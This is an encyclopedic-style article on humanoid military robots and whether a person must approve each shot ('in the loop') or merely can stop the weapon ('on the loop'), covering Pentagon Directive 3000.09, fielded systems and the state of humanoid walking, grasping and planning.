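# Humanoid Military Robots and Human Control of Weapons: In the Loop or On the Loop

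## Humanoid military robots and the decision to fire

A humanoid military robot is a machine with two legs, two arms and hands that an army uses, or hopes to use, for work soldiers do now. Its designers want it to move through buildings and handle equipment made for people. During 2026, armed forces and companies in the United States, China and Ukraine tested these robots, mainly for carrying supplies, scouting and placing explosives. Some makers also want them to carry weapons, which raises the question of whether a soldier, the robot's software, or some mixture of the two should decide to shoot.

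### Humanoids, ground robots and drones

Engineers have no strict definition of a humanoid. Silicon Chip's *Humanoid Robots, Part 1* (2025) lists the usual features: a head, a torso, two arms, two legs and roughly human size. The French review Conflits treats walking as the most important feature. It classes a machine that rolls on wheels at the end of false legs as a wheeled robot, even if it looks human from the waist up, and anything under a metre tall as a scale model of what an army would want. For military use, hands matter about as much as legs, because the appeal of the human shape is that the robot could use equipment soldiers already have.

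Armies have used ground robots for years, but hardly any look like people. They are usually called uncrewed ground vehicles and are low platforms on wheels or tracks that may carry a stretcher, ammunition, mine-clearing gear or a gun. Fortune (2018) reported that the US Army had fielded a record 800 robots in 18 months and had ordered more than 1,200 medium-sized robots weighing under 165 pounds (75 kg) each.

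Ukraine now uses ground robots on a much larger scale. Its forces ran 31,398 supply and evacuation missions with them in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*. The same report puts the robots' share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3%. The machines are cheap by military standards, costing from about $1,000 to $64,000, according to UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*, which cites the Associated Press.

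Most of this is support work, but some of the vehicles fight. In early November 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) described an assault by ground robots alone, which Russian drones defeated. Adevărul's *Ucraina a lansat primul atac mecanizat cu roboți din istorie*, a second-hand newspaper account, lists two robots with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank weapons, and eight carrying explosives to blow themselves up at the target.

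In Ukraine, cheap uncrewed aircraft, usually just called drones, do much of the surveillance and striking. They are also the chief danger to anything that moves on the ground, including robots. Neither these aircraft nor ordinary ground vehicles work well inside buildings. According to 24 Kanal's *Німецькі роботи-солдати*, a wheeled or tracked robot can haul ammunition or fire from a remote-controlled mount, while a human-shaped machine could in principle open doors and use ordinary tools.

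### The steps of an attack

An attack involves a series of decisions, which soldiers often call the kill chain, although the phrase "the decision to fire" suggests a single moment. Suppose a robot with a rifle guards the entrance to a damaged apartment block, and its operator, in a cellar two kilometres away, watches video from its cameras.

The first step is to detect something. A thermal camera registers a warm shape in a doorway across the street, and software draws a box around it on the operator's screen. Next, a person or a machine has to identify the shape. Software trained on enough pictures may quickly recognise a human being. It is far harder to tell whether that person is an enemy soldier, a resident fetching water or a soldier trying to surrender, and under the law of war, whether an attack is lawful depends on the answer.

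Then the robot has to track the man, keeping its camera and perhaps its rifle on him as he walks behind a parked car and comes out again. Software is good at this, but if it loses him and picks up a different man who steps out from behind the same car, every later decision will be about the wrong person.

By now three people are in the street. Selecting a target means choosing which of them to attack, if any. Approving the attack means permitting force against that particular person. Designs differ most at this point, since some require a person to consent and others go ahead unless a person objects. Person and machine can also share the next step, firing. The operator may press the button while the software waits until the barrel lines up. The last step is to assess whether the shot hit the target, whether it hit anyone else, and whether the target can still fight. The law protects a soldier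 whose wounds have put him out of the fight, so an error here can make a second shot unlawful even if the first was lawful.

A different person or system can decide at each step. Software might detect and track, the operator might identify and select, and a commander on the radio might approve. Ground robots in Ukraine are currently used in roughly this way. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) says that people still drive most of the vehicles by remote control, and that any autonomy tends to cover single tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions the system has identified. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's centre for artificial intelligence, similarly said in an interview relayed by UNIAN that artificial intelligence makes it possible to "automate part of the chain of engagement", and that the goal is battlefield effectiveness, not complete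 autonomy.

Asking whether a robot is autonomous is therefore useful only when the question specifies a step. Most definitions of weapon autonomy are based on two functions, choosing a particular target and using force against it, which officials call selecting and engaging. The earlier steps also matter because they determine what the person approving the use of force sees. An operator who sees only the boxes that software has drawn can choose only among the targets it has found, and may know little about them beyond the software's labels.

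### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Reports on military robots often confuse three relations between person and machine. One is remote control, in which a person makes the machine's choices from a distance, moment by moment. Soldiers operate the Droid TW 12.7, a Ukrainian ground robot with a heavy machine gun, this way. *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026) reports that one of these robots held a position against Russian attackers for 45 days, with soldiers doing the fighting from elsewhere.

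Automation means that a machine gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger. A landmine, for example, explodes no matter who steps on it. Mike LeBlanc, a former US Marine and co-founder of the American robot company Foundation Future Industries, uses this example to defend armed robots in CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?*. He argues that armies have long used weapons that kill friend and enemy alike, and that artificial intelligence can only decide better than a pit with spikes in it. The comparison is partly fair, but it sets a very low bar. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty because a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. Unlike a mine, a robot with a rifle can also move from place to place and harm the wrong people in each.

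An autonomous machine uses what its sensors detect to choose among possible actions in pursuit of a goal that people have set. In 2026, a ground robot operated by a regiment of Ukraine's National Guard drove nearly 20 kilometres without an operator's intervention. According to UA.News, the soldiers first scanned the route with a laser sensor and built a three-dimensional model of it, and the robot then used cameras and other sensors to find its path and spot obstacles. The regiment calls this the first combat mission of its kind in the world, a claim based on its own account and video. The robot's autonomy was narrow, since people chose and mapped the route beforehand, and the soldiers describe only driving, with no mention of the robot choosing anyone to shoot.

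The boundaries between these categories are vague. A robot that follows a mapped route and brakes for a fallen tree is closer to automation than one that finds its own way through an unknown town. A single machine may also drive autonomously while a person aims its gun by remote control.

Armies want more autonomy largely because remote control depends on a connection. Enemy jamming, bad weather or a hill can break a radio link. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but RAND notes that it limits the robot's range and that a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut it. The National Guard regiment gives the same reason for its self-driving robot, which can keep moving when the Starlink satellite service drops out, and adds that operators freed from steering can watch for mines and attack drones. These are good reasons for letting a vehicle drive itself home with a wounded soldier aboard,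 but they are harder to accept for an armed vehicle, because an operator who loses the link can no longer approve a shot or call one off.

### Legs against wheels and tracks

The makers' main argument for giving a military robot a human body is that armies have already designed nearly everything around one. LeBlanc told CBN that his company's humanoids would get into Humvees, pick up the M4 rifle and stand behind a heavy machine gun, and that no other form of robot could use that whole arsenal. Buildings also favor a human shape, since stairs, doors, cellars and narrow corridors suit people and stop most vehicles. An army could then send a robot through a door ahead of its soldiers without buying special equipment for it.

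The other half of the case for these robots is that they could reduce the risk to soldiers. "We think there's a moral imperative to put these robots into war," LeBlanc says in The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), meaning in place of soldiers. Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* claims that a humanoid fighting at close quarters could also do less harm to bystanders than an air strike.

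Sparing soldiers is a serious reason to use robots, but not to prefer humanoids, since wheeled robots spare soldiers too. A Ukrainian soldier who directs wheeled robots from a basement near Kostiantynivka told reporters that whatever the robot does, a soldier does not have to do. The case for the human form therefore has to rest on jobs that cheaper vehicles cannot do.

In *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, the defence analyst Parakilas (2026) doubts that they can. Drawing on the experience of Ukraine, he argues that wheeled and tracked robots keep major advantages over two-legged ones because they are simpler, cost less, present a lower profile and may well survive longer. The mechanics support his argument. A walking robot needs powered joints at the hip, knee and ankle and must constantly keep its balance on mud and rubble, so one broken joint can make it fall.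 A tracked vehicle has fewer parts that can fail and doesn't need to balance when standing still. It can also hide behind a low bank that would leave an upright robot exposed from the chest up, on a battlefield where drones target anything visible.

Humanoids also drain their batteries quickly because they walk on two legs and work many joints, as The Business Standard's *Could humanoid robots become the next soldiers on the battlefield?* points out, and there are few places to recharge near a front line. Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from a manufacturer, Foundation, which sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine for trials in 2026. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2*, the trials showed that the robots needed stronger joints, longer running time and the ability to get up after a fall. The company says its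 next model fixes some of these problems.

RAND grants that wheels cope with only some kinds of ground and that infantry can climb, jump and wade where robots cannot follow. On the U.S. Army website, Alexander Kott, then chief scientist of the US Army's research laboratory, argued that mountains, forests and cities give soldiers the best cover from drones, and that legged machines could go there with them. He conceded that legged robots seem to use energy poorly. The University of Edinburgh's *Challenges facing the next generation of legged robots* reports that these machines increasingly handle terrain that has long been hard for wheels or tracks, but that the cost and robustness of the hardware remain hurdles.

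But the arguments for legs don't by themselves justify a two-legged robot, since four-legged robots already exist, stand lower and balance more easily. Chinese state media treat the two types as partners. Global Times' *China unveils humanoid robot soldier, showcases human-machine combat integration* describes four-legged machines as suited to tight spaces and carrying weapons, and the humanoid as suited to places built for people. That leaves the humanoid a fairly small role of its own, mostly working indoors and driving vehicles. Even this role depends on hands, which LeBlanc himself calls one of the biggest hardware problems still to solve.

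A Ukrainian platoon commander complains that the cost of ground robots adds up when the enemy destroys three or four in a week. At that rate of loss, a humanoid would justify its price only if it could do something valuable that a wheeled robot could not.

### From posing with weapons to using them

News coverage up to 4 December 2026 contains no independently confirmed case of a humanoid robot firing on an enemy. In September Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, set the challenge of achieving the first "confirmed battlefield result using a humanoid robot" within six months, which implies that he knew of none. The Phantom has held a revolver and a shotgun in demonstrations for journalists, and a picture in ntv's *Eric Trumps humanoide Kampfroboter kommen näher* (2026) shows one loading a mortar. China's new military humanoid crawled and placed a dummy demolition charge on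 state television, but The Straits Times' *China unveils humanoid military robot ahead of Zhuhai air show*, carrying a Reuters report, says it was unclear whether any operational unit had received such robots. These were all demonstrations, and a robot that can hold a weapon in a demonstration may still be far from able to use it in combat.

Forecasts differ on when humanoid robots will be used in war. In Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026), the chief executive of a firm testing humanoids in Ukraine gives 2027 as the earliest date, though he has a commercial interest in selling them. The German arms maker Rheinmetall expects its first prototypes in 15 to 18 months, and UA.News' *Rheinmetall is developing humanoid combat robots* infers from this that combat use is unlikely before the 2030s. The US Army is still exploring how it might use humanoids and held a competition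 on the subject, which Terrill (2026) covered in October in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*.

Foundation says it supports military use of its robots on condition that a person keeps the final decision on force, and it does not rule out armed versions if the US military asks for them. A maker could claim to meet this condition with a robot that waits for its operator's permission before every shot, or with one that picks its target and fires unless the operator steps in. The question is whether a person must approve each shot an armed robot fires, or whether it is enough that a person can stop it.

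## Human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

A weapon has a human in the loop when it cannot attack until a person approves the attack. It has a human on the loop when it can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If nobody can step in before it fires, the human is out of the loop. Engineers use "loop" for a cycle in which a machine measures something, acts on the result and measures again, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In a weapon, the cycle runs from finding a target to attacking it.

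### Origins of the terms

The phrase "human in the loop" is much older than today's armed robots. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without one. Pedelty's scheme had no middle category for systems that a person only supervises.

*Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, was one of the first to define all three terms clearly. As DiNapoli quotes it, the report defines in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and use force "only with a human command". On-the-loop robots can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Out-of-the-loop robots can do both "without any human input or interaction".

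These distinctions clarified a confused debate. A commentary on the blog Duck of Minerva observed that people had previously confused fully autonomous weapons with drones, most of which pilots flew by remote control. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher called the report a scathing critique but credited it with starting an important debate about whether taking humans out of the loop is lawful.

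The US Department of Defense issued its own policy, Directive 3000.09, two days after the report (Human Rights Watch, 2013). The directive avoided the campaigners' "loop" terms, and the two vocabularies have never quite matched. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator".

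American officials kept using the term "loop" in speeches and hearings, with varying meanings. DiNapoli collects several examples. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded the air defence of North America, told senators that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to decide "at the speed of relevance". A year later Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, said his side had no authority to take the human out of the loop. By 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

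According to an essay in Providence, officials keep reassuring worried audiences that Pentagon policy guarantees a human in the loop, but the Pentagon has never had such a policy, except for decisions about using nuclear weapons.

### Three tests

The three arrangements differ in who starts the attack on a particular target, what happens if the person says nothing, and whether the person can still act in time.

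| | Who starts the attack? | What happens if the person says nothing? | Can the person act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A person, by approving it | The weapon holds its fire | Yes, because the weapon waits |
| On the loop | The machine | The attack goes ahead | Yes, during the veto window |
| Out of the loop | The machine | The attack goes ahead | No |

For example, a robot with a rifle might guard a damaged apartment block while its operator watches from a cellar. The software marks a man in a doorway as an enemy. At that moment a shell lands near the cellar and the operator looks away from his screen. If the operator is in the loop, the robot keeps its rifle on the man but doesn't shoot, because the operator hasn't approved it. If the operator is on the loop, the robot counts down for perhaps ten seconds and then shoots, because the operator hasn't stopped it.

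This default on silence is the most reliable way to tell "in" from "on". Asking who starts the attack is less reliable because somebody always gives an order at some point, and the answer depends on which order counts as the start. The example in the Providence essay is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A fighter pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a chosen volume of sky, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to hit it. The pilot is in the loop if the loop includes the decision to launch, but out of it if the loop covers only the choice of a course to the target.

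DiNapoli finds the same ambiguity in adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop of driving, since she steers and decides when to switch the system on, but only on the loop of managing speed and distance. The US Air Force is developing an uncrewed "loyal wingman" to fly with crewed fighters, and Frank Kendall, then its secretary, compared the pilot's job to calling plays in football. It is debatable whether a pilot who calls a play is in the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. DiNapoli concludes that the Pentagon should stop using the loop to evaluate artificial intelligence.

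He is right that the term means little until someone says which decision it covers. For weapons, a fairly simple fix is to define the loop around the decision to attack a particular person or object, and then ask what happens if the human does nothing. If a pilot carrying an AMRAAM does nothing, the missile doesn't launch, so that pilot is in the loop. If a wingman aircraft could pick out and shoot down a target after receiving one general instruction, its pilot would be on the loop at best.

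DiNapoli's complaint that the loop sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement is harder to answer. An operator who approves two hundred attacks a day without looking at any of them is still in the loop. The silence test shows whether a machine needs a person's consent, but not how much thought the person gave before consenting.

If the operator does nothing, the weapon attacks whether he is on the loop or out of it. The difference is how long he has to veto the attack after the machine shows him a target. In ten seconds he might notice that the figure in the doorway is a child and press the stop button, but in half a second he could not, even if he is officially a supervisor. The distinction between on and out of the loop therefore fades as the time for a veto shrinks, whereas the distinction between in and on the loop is sharp, because a weapon either needs approval to fire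 or doesn't.

A broken radio link has the same effect as an operator who doesn't respond. An in-the-loop robot that loses its link can't start a new attack, which may be disastrous for soldiers relying on it. An on-the-loop robot carries on with nobody able to stop it, unless its designers made it hold fire when the signal drops.

### The Pentagon's categories

Directive 3000.09 uses its own terms to classify weapons. The definitions here come from its 2023 revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Newer definitions may replace them, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. Senator Gallego (2026) dates that order to 5 June.

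The 2023 text defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once activated. If its design also lets an operator step in and end the attack, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" most closely with operator-supervised ones. That leaves "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons without a supervisor. The category matters because most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, while semi-autonomous ones do not.

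The match is imperfect, partly because the Pentagon counts operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. An official who refers to an autonomous weapon may therefore mean one with a human supervisor who can stop it. A smaller source of confusion, as *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* points out, is that the 2023 revision replaced "human operator" with "operator" in the definitions. The new term could be read to include a computer, although the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person.

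The definition of operator-supervised weapons has a more serious gap. It requires that operators be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which may be after the first shot. This matters little for a gun that defends a ship against missiles, because a few wasted rounds usually do little harm, but a rifle pointed at a man in a doorway may do all the damage with its first shot.

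The semi-autonomous category is also broader than "in the loop" might suggest. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets and set the exact moment of firing, as long as an operator chooses which targets to attack. Homing missiles that need no guidance after launch also qualify. Some of these find their target only once they are in the air, and the directive relies on the crew's procedures to maximize the chance that nothing else is in view when the missile's seeker turns on. The missile can still hit something that the person who approved the attack never saw.

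The Department of Defense's 2012 text stated that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost contact with its operator, it must not select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen. The corresponding paragraph of the 2023 text omits this rule, so designers now have to infer it from the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

### A tank formation that scatters

The fit is worst for specific target groups. When a person approves an attack on one tank, the weapon attacks that tank, but when the person approves a group, the machine may decide which members to hit and in what order. The directive defines such a group as discrete, for example "a particular formation of enemy tanks", and excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. An operator may therefore send a semi-autonomous weapon against a particular group of tanks on a road, but not against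 any tank of that model it meets.

Just Security describes a case that is hard to classify using this distinction. A reconnaissance aircraft spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade sends a swarm of drones to destroy it. At launch, the mission fits the definition almost word for word, but the tanks break formation and hide while the swarm is in the air.

Suppose nine tanks were on the road, and the drones now find three in a wood and one behind a barn. Their software can recognise a tank and perhaps its model, but it can't determine whether these four were among the original nine unless a sensor has tracked each vehicle since the formation broke up. One may have come from elsewhere or even belong to the brigade's own side. If the drones attack anyway, they are relying on a target type and a search area, and under the directive a type is not a specific target group.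 The weapon would then be operating autonomously, although the army had bought and launched it as semi-autonomous.

The silence test also gives two results here. If the brigade commander had said nothing at the start, no drone would have flown, so he was in the loop for the attack on the formation. But he doesn't know about the tank behind the barn, and the drones will attack it if he says nothing. For that tank, he is on the loop if he can still call off the drones and out of the loop if he cannot.

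A commander might reply that he meant to destroy those tanks wherever they hid within five kilometres, and that anything shaped like a tank there was almost certainly one of them. Behind enemy lines, with no friendly forces nearby, he may well be right. The directive leaves room for this reading, since it requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time and area the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from its operator. Just Security takes the stricter view that searching for scattered tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and calls for the Pentagon to clarify how tightly its definition limits a group.

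The safest design would require a new approval whenever the group the operator saw breaks up. This would take time and would be impossible without a radio link. The case for asking again is much stronger when the targets are people than when they are tanks. If an operator approved an attack on four soldiers who then ran into an apartment block, a robot that followed them would meet residents on the stairs, and being inside the search area would not make every adult there an enemy.

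### Weapons that test the definitions

The best-known weapon with a human on the loop is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles. In automatic mode it searches for, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself, but the crew can order it to stop. It works this way because a missile flying at the speed of sound covers two kilometres in about six seconds, which leaves the crew little time to decide whether to fire. The crew can instead choose a mode in which the gun tracks the missile but waits for a sailor to fire, which puts the sailor in the loop. The Patriot air-defence system offers its crews a similar choice.

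Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, and according to Just Security, it was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Its crew launches it against transmitting radars without picking out a particular one. The drone's task is simpler than that of an armed robot in a town, because a military radar emits a signal that civilians do not.

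Russia's V2U would be a more worrying case if the reports are true. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, an explosive drone that can circle over an area before diving on a target. According to Just Security, Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. That would put the human out of the loop. But the description comes from a country at war with Russia, and the weapon's capabilities don't show how its users actually operated it.

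Other weapons keep a person in the loop until late in the attack, then complete it autonomously. A pilot largely controlled earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, another loitering munition, until the final dive. These versions could keep pursuing a target after losing their link, but only if an operator had already chosen it.

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that the operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and that each drone could adjust its course after losing contact, identify and rank targets with its camera, and detonate by itself. The drones would count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition if each group was specific enough. The operators' choices were also more dependable than the brigade's choice of a tank formation, because parked aircraft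 are unlikely to scatter while a drone covers the last stretch.

There is less agreement about the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone that Libyan government forces used in the country's civil war. According to Just Security, a 2021 United Nations report described its use against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection between drone and operator. Some analysts concluded it had acted as a fully autonomous weapon. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes.

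The missing connection doesn't settle the dispute, because an operator could have chosen a vehicle before the link broke and left the drone to finish the attack, as with the Switchblade. Classifying the Kargu-2's attacks requires knowing who or what picked out each truck or fighter, and when. A photograph of the wreckage can't show this, but the mission record might, if the drone kept one and investigators obtained it.

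### The same hardware under different orders

The Altius, a family of drones from the American company Anduril, is the clearest example of a weapon that can change category. Just Security reports that the drones, using Anduril's Lattice software, can recognise and follow targets and coordinate as a group to find and attack them. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort once the drone has found a possible target. By that account, a weapon that can operate with a person on the loop has a person in the loop when soldiers use it. The account comes from the seller, however, and differs from its marketing.

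An army can move a weapon from one category to another without changing its parts, by switching its mode or issuing a new order. Hardware and software set the upper limit on autonomy, since no order can make a plain remote-controlled gun choose its own targets. Below that limit, policy determines how autonomous the weapon is. Just Security observes that militaries already field some weapons that could operate fully autonomously but are kept semi-autonomous by doctrine and policy alone.

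Under the Pentagon's directive, officials treat a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous when deciding whether it needs senior approval. Commanders may not change a weapon that did not need this approval into one that does unless they get the approval. These rules are sensible, but they apply only to the US military and depend on someone checking which mode is in use.

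Some restrictions are also harder to remove than others. If a weapon's software has no mode for attacking without approval, a commander would need engineers to add one. If the mode exists behind a password, the commander needs only the password, and if only a standing order forbids its use, the commander can change that order by radio during a battle. A maker's promise that a person keeps the final decision is therefore incomplete unless the maker also explains what enforces the restriction and who can switch it off. The same humanoid could wait for approval one day and fire after a ten-second countdown the next, with no visible change in its appearance.

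### The landmine argument

A landmine puts the human out of the loop by all three tests. The soldier who buries it doesn't know who will step on it, and nobody approves the explosion or can stop it. Mike LeBlanc starts from this fact when he defends armed robots, arguing that they would at least choose targets better than a mine does.

His argument assumes that armies have long used weapons that kill without anyone choosing the victim, that people accept those weapons, and that a machine with artificial intelligence would make better decisions than a mine, which makes none. He leaves the second assumption unstated. If all three hold, an armed robot would kill fewer people by mistake and would cross no moral line that armies have not already crossed.

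The premise about history is true, so a weapon that kills without a human decision would not be new. LeBlanc could also have added that a mine may stay deadly for decades after a war, whereas a robot's battery runs down and its owner can recall it.

The premise that mines are accepted is much weaker, since most states have joined the 1997 Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines. A separate agreement restricts the use of mines by many of the states that haven't joined. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Governments evidently disagree about whether a weapon that cannot recognise its victim is acceptable, so the example of mines can't show that it is. The Pentagon doesn't treat mines as a precedent for autonomous weapons either, since Directive 3000.09 excludes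 them.

The claim that a robot would decide better is plausible for any one encounter, though LeBlanc offers no test results to support it. Sarah Pearson of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, told CBN that the technology would have to be mature and the right guardrails in place before machines made decisions. Even if robots make fewer errors per encounter, they may not cause fewer wrongful deaths, because a moving robot meets many more people than a mine does.

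If a robot that mistakes one civilian in a hundred for a fighter patrols a town and meets 500 civilians, it will misidentify about five of them. A mine is worse in any single encounter, since it can't distinguish civilians from fighters at all, but it explodes only once, and an army can map and fence the ground where it lies.

The comparison also leaves out what the robot would replace. LeBlanc wants humanoids to carry rifles and stand behind machine guns. Soldiers do this now, and remote-controlled vehicles like Ukraine's Droid TW 12.7 have begun to do it. In both cases a person chooses each target, so a robot could be far better than a mine and still be worse than the soldier or the vehicle. Foundation says a person will keep the final decision on force. If that means approving every shot, the company doesn't need the landmine argument, which is relevant only to a machine that can fire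 without approval.

The argument works for one narrow use. Where an army would otherwise lay mines, such as along a fenced and marked strip of border, a gun that could recognise a child and hold its fire would be an improvement. The gun could be fixed in place, so this use would not require a humanoid robot.

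## What is autonomous in a humanoid robot

A humanoid robot that needs a person's approval before every shot still does many other things without it. Its control has five layers: balance and walking, handling objects, planning a task, recognising people and things, and choosing a target and firing. As of 2026, some of these layers work far better than others, and a remote operator can take over most but not all of them.

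### Balance and walking

Most new humanoids walk with a learned policy, a neural network that turns readings from the joints and cameras into commands for the motors. Engineers usually train it in a simulator by reinforcement learning. Virtual robots try to cross the ground, a program scores each attempt for progress and staying upright, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to favour actions that scored well. The engineers then copy the network to a real robot, often with no further training.

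Humanoids can walk very well on stairs and firm ground. In *SSR* (2026), a humanoid climbed laboratory stairs 20 times out of 20, came down them just as reliably, and walked 1.3 kilometres through an industrial park in 40 minutes without a misstep. Success rates are lower on harder courses. In *RPL* (2026), a robot finished six out of ten runs over about 200 metres of slopes, stairs and stepping stones, where one misstep ended the run. *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026) reports 37 successes in 40 trials on stairs, stepping stones, gaps and beams, but includes no tests on unstructured outdoor ground. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) describes a four-minute walk over staircases without a fall, but also shows a robot slipping and falling after it stepped on the edge of a stair.

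*UniReLo* (2026) trains a single policy to stand up after a fall and walk on, and counts an attempt as successful only if the robot does both without falling again. Foundation's Phantom MK-1 could not recover from a fall, according to Humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*, which relays a BBC report.

Nobody can balance a humanoid by remote control. The policy in *RPL* runs 50 times a second on the robot's own computer, far faster than a person can react. When an operator in a motion-capture suit lifts a leg, he sends only the movement he wants, and the robot's software works out how to make it without falling. Even a fully teleoperated humanoid is therefore autonomous in its lowest layer of control. Its operator also cannot simply switch it off, because without power to its legs it falls over, whereas a tracked vehicle stops.

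### Grasping and handling objects

Robots learn to use their hands mainly by imitation. A person wearing a headset or sensor gloves performs a task through the robot many times, and a network learns to produce similar movements from similar camera images. The network usually performs somewhat worse than the person. On the same tasks in *HumDex* (2026), operators succeeded in 91.7% of attempts, and networks trained on their recordings succeeded in 80%.

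The other method is to practise in simulation. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, used it to teach a humanoid to open doors. They first trained a "teacher" network that received the exact position of the door and handle, which a real robot wouldn't have. A "student" network then learned to match the teacher using only camera images and the robot's sense of its own joints. Finally, the student practised without the teacher, with a reward mainly for getting through the door. In simulated tests, students trained without varied colours, textures and lighting got through 5% to 20% of doors, depending on the type, while those trained with the full range got through 81% to 86%.

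The finished robot succeeded on real doors 83% of the time. Expert operators driving the same robot succeeded 80% of the time, and novices with less than a day's experience 60%. The lead over the experts is small, but the gap with the novices would matter to an army that has to train operators quickly. It gives commanders a practical reason to let software handle this layer, whatever they think about human control of weapons.

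*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, Penco and colleagues, 2026) takes a more traditional approach, in which an expert assembles the behaviour from reusable steps. The US Navy's research office partly funded the work, and one of the funding agreements is called "Breaching", the military term for forcing a way in. The humanoid approached and opened a door in 23 of 23 attempts, but all were on the same laboratory door on the same night. The team did not repeat the full walk through the doorway because the robot's walking was too unreliable and a fall might have damaged it.

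Small failure rates compound over a mission. If a robot gets through each door 83% of the time and the failures are independent, it will get through five doors only about 39% of the time. Moving objects are also harder to handle than still ones. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), a robot arm controlled by the baseline model succeeded in 61.3% of attempts with still objects and 28.8% with moving ones.

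A person can control this layer directly. *HuMiT* (2026) measured a median delay of 65 milliseconds between the operator's movement and the robot's, and *Teleopit* (2026) measured roughly 50 to 150 milliseconds over Wi-Fi. A military link with relays over several kilometres would probably be slower. *GAE* (2026) notes that designers of humanoid controllers rarely make quick response under real-world delays an explicit goal.

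### Planning a task from an instruction

The planning layer turns an order such as "search the second floor" into steps. According to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*, the Phantom uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to translate instructions into motion. Its software also includes a world model, which Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* describes as a system that predicts how the physical surroundings will change, whereas a language model predicts the next word. Both articles rely on the company's own description.

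Many laboratories combine planning and handling in one vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Published success rates vary widely. *LM-X* (2026) trained three such models on seven real tasks and then compared them on those tasks, where they averaged 73.5%, 50.7% and 36.4%. The model in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) scored 92.5% on short, familiar tasks. On longer tasks with unfamiliar objects, with credit for each completed step, it scored 82.5%, compared with 47.5% for a baseline without its extra training. The technology is improving, but these are tabletop tasks in which a failure, such as dropping a towel, does little harm.

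*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) recorded unstable grips, poor aim and "repetition loops" in tests on a cheap robot arm. ACT, an older imitation-learning method, moved a pen successfully 75% of the time but never succeeded in sorting objects by colour.

Better evidence about whole missions comes from a wheeled robot. A longer work under the same title as Calvert's paper, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), describes a delivery robot that opened doors and rode lifts in occupied buildings. It completed 88.6% of 79 runs in one building and 80% of 40 in another. Those rates are respectable for a delivery robot, but it did not have to balance on legs or face an enemy.

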